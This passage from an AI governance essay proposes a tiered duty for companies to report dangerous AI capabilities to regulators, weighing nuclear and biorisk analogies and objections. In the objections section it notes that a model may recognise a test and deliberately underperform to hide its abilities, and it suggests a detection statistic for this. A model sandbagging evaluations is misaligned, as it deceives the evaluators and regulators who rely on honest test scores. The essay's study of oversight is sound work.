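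In the original case, this duty requires a report on the planned change in month 4, an alarm notice in month 7 and an urgent notice in month 9. At the doubled pace, they fall in months 4, 6 and 7. The urgent notice then gives one month's warning, whereas the calendar-based rule gave none. Most of the improvement comes from retesting immediately. The rest comes from adding the rise expected before the next test to the margin, because a margin that covers only measurement error is too small when scores rise by 8 points a month.

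The duty would work less well for a capability that had no good test. The company would still report the change of plan in month 4, but it would have no score to calculate the time left from. The three-month schedule should not apply then, and a one-month schedule seems more sensible, at least until someone builds a test.

### How this compares with published proposals

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the US government should run the development of very powerful AI if it took it over. She recommends that technical teams report to the project's leaders on a regular schedule, each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) increases by a set amount, and when any capability on a list appears. In the company frameworks she reviewed, OpenAI tested its models after every twofold increase in effective compute,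 Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase.

If algorithms become six times as efficient in a year and training compute stays the same, effective compute doubles about every 4.6 months. It reaches four times its starting level after 9.3 months and six times after twelve. In the original case, a twofold rule would require reports in months 5 and 10, while a sixfold rule would not require one until the model was dangerous. This trigger makes reports more frequent when research speeds up, but the company has to measure its own efficiency, so the trigger is better as an addition to the quarterly schedule than as a replacement.

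She also wants a "significant buffer" between the level at which teams must report a capability and the level at which the project must pause. The paper does not say how large the buffer should be, but the worked case suggests a way to calculate it. Suppose the government needs two months to act, and testing and reporting take another month. If scores rise by 2 points a month, the company should report at 64% to leave three months before scores reach 70%. At 4 points a month it should report at 58%, and at 8 points a month at 46%. Defining the buffer in law as a number of months, rather than a fixed number of points, would therefore prevent the warning time from shrinking as research accelerated.

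For unexpected capabilities, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time such information took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department runs exercises that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes. For AI, saving minutes matters much less than avoiding weeks of internal argument, but the drills would be worth copying because a company that has never sent an urgent notice may not know who can authorise one.

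Intermediate warning levels can also create a buffer. A company keeps its highest threshold but adds lower ones, each tied to a single step that usually stops an attacker. For biology, one level might depend on how long a novice takes to complete a harmless laboratory task with the model's help, and another on how often an expert has to correct the model. The company sets the levels before it sees the results. Partial evidence then counts in favour of extra precautions, even if it doesn't prove that the model can enable a whole attack.

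This approach probably suits biology better than the running sum does, because studies with human volunteers are too expensive to repeat every month. The two can be combined by using cheap monthly tests to decide when to run the next study. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) similarly argues for telling regulators when a model approaches a dangerous threshold, which would fit the "tiered management" of emergencies that China's State Council favours.

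To give governments earlier warning, Barnett recommends mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI hardware, with particular attention to progress in automating research. He counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a harmful successor. The fictional company's model might have met that definition around month 4, when it was still far from able to mount an attack. Barnett accepts that nobody yet knows how to measure when a system can give that much help, so he recommends acting early.

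He is right that a test of cyberattack skills alone would trigger reporting too late. The tiered duty partly deals with this by requiring a report when AI takes on a new research role. It could also require a separate series of tests on research skills, with its own threshold. But if a government wanted to stop development at that earlier point, eight months' notice of a cyber capability would not help it, and the whole schedule would have to start earlier.

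### Objections and replies

Many critics think AI is too unlike nuclear material for the comparison to be useful. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, it has no scarce input like plutonium that governments can withhold, and its strategic value rises gradually, whereas a state either has nuclear weapons or does not.

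These arguments are strong against an attempt to stop AI from spreading, but weaker against a reporting duty, which doesn't require a government to withhold anything. Nuclear regulators also faced gradual change when they had to set a threshold for uranium enrichment. The article favours models such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the international civil aviation body, but drug and aviation regulators depend on reports too.

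Verification is a more serious difference. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of material, but that there is no equivalent way to check AI capabilities. It warns that an "IAEA for AI" could copy the institution without the evidence that makes it work.

METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this concern. Its evaluators had unusually good access, yet much of the non-public evidence they saw had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A government could receive the unredacted version, but much of the evidence would still be open to interpretation. The best reply is that the tiered duty would require companies to report while the evidence is ambiguous, so it can be useful without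 the precision of nuclear accounting. But it can't provide the same confidence that a company has declared everything.

*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* criticises the comparison with pathogens because pathogens attack a fairly well-defined target, the human body, while AI could cause harm through computers, infrastructure, markets or politics. This is a good reason for the reporting duty to include a general rule for unexpected findings as well as a list of dangerous skills. The essay also says that AI has no reporting standards and nobody to receive reports. That is less true now that California and the EU have both, and it was always a better argument for creating them than for rejecting the comparison. The essay accepts that similar strategies can sometimes work in both fields.

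*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz concludes that much of their value does not depend on AI closely resembling nuclear technology, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. The compute trigger in the worked case is an example, because its failure shows what a better trigger has to measure.

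The reports seem unlikely to overwhelm regulators, because Belfield expects oversight to concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest companies. Ten companies would send 40 quarterly reports a year, plus notices of planned changes. If each company tracked 20 running sums, each with a 3% chance of a false alarm per year, the regulator would receive about six false alarms a year.

That estimate assumes that each month's error is independent of the last. Bourazas shows that a running sum designed to give one false alarm in 200 tests gives one in 38 if the correlation between successive results is 0.5. With that correlation, the ten companies might produce around 30 false alarms a year, still fewer than one a week. Removing predictable error, as nuclear analysts do, would reduce the number.

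Companies could also game the tests, for example by choosing weak tools or training a model to do badly on known tasks. The fixed forecast, the outside retest and the rule on planned changes all make this harder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for legislation that include placing evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). These evaluators could run the tests themselves and see whether the company was using better tools elsewhere.

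Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform. The company could watch for this with a second running sum that detects scores falling below the forecast. If a model began to hide its abilities in month 6, its scores would probably drop or stop rising, and the second sum would start to climb. Running both sums would roughly double the number of false alarms. The second sum would not catch a model that had hidden the same amount of ability from the beginning, so the reporting duty can't be based on scores alone.

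The objection I find hardest to answer is not about cheating at all.

Rules may lock in poor measures, so that companies and regulators keep monitoring a number that no longer tracks the danger. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found researchers divided over "red lines" that would trigger a large response. One participant said that the more concrete a line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of runaway self-improvement. Another worried that lines drawn too early could obstruct beneficial work.

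A precise threshold can also be hard to use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had defined its higher threshold for automated research fairly precisely but had not said how it would measure it. Lewis's *General capability* (2026) raises a deeper problem, arguing that AI capability has no constant unit. The running sum can still work, because it only compares scores on one test with a forecast for the same test. The estimate of time left is affected more, because it assumes that the next 10 points will take as long as the last 10.

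Lawmakers can limit the damage by keeping particular tests out of the statute. The law would require a fixed forecast, an outside retest and deadlines based on the time left, and the regulator would review the tests and thresholds at least once a year. When a test changed, the company would run the old and new versions side by side for a few months, so that it could not use the change to erase an open alarm. An imperfect measure also does less harm as a reporting trigger than as a red line, because a mistake would lead to a phone call and a retest, rather than possibly stopping a whole research programme.
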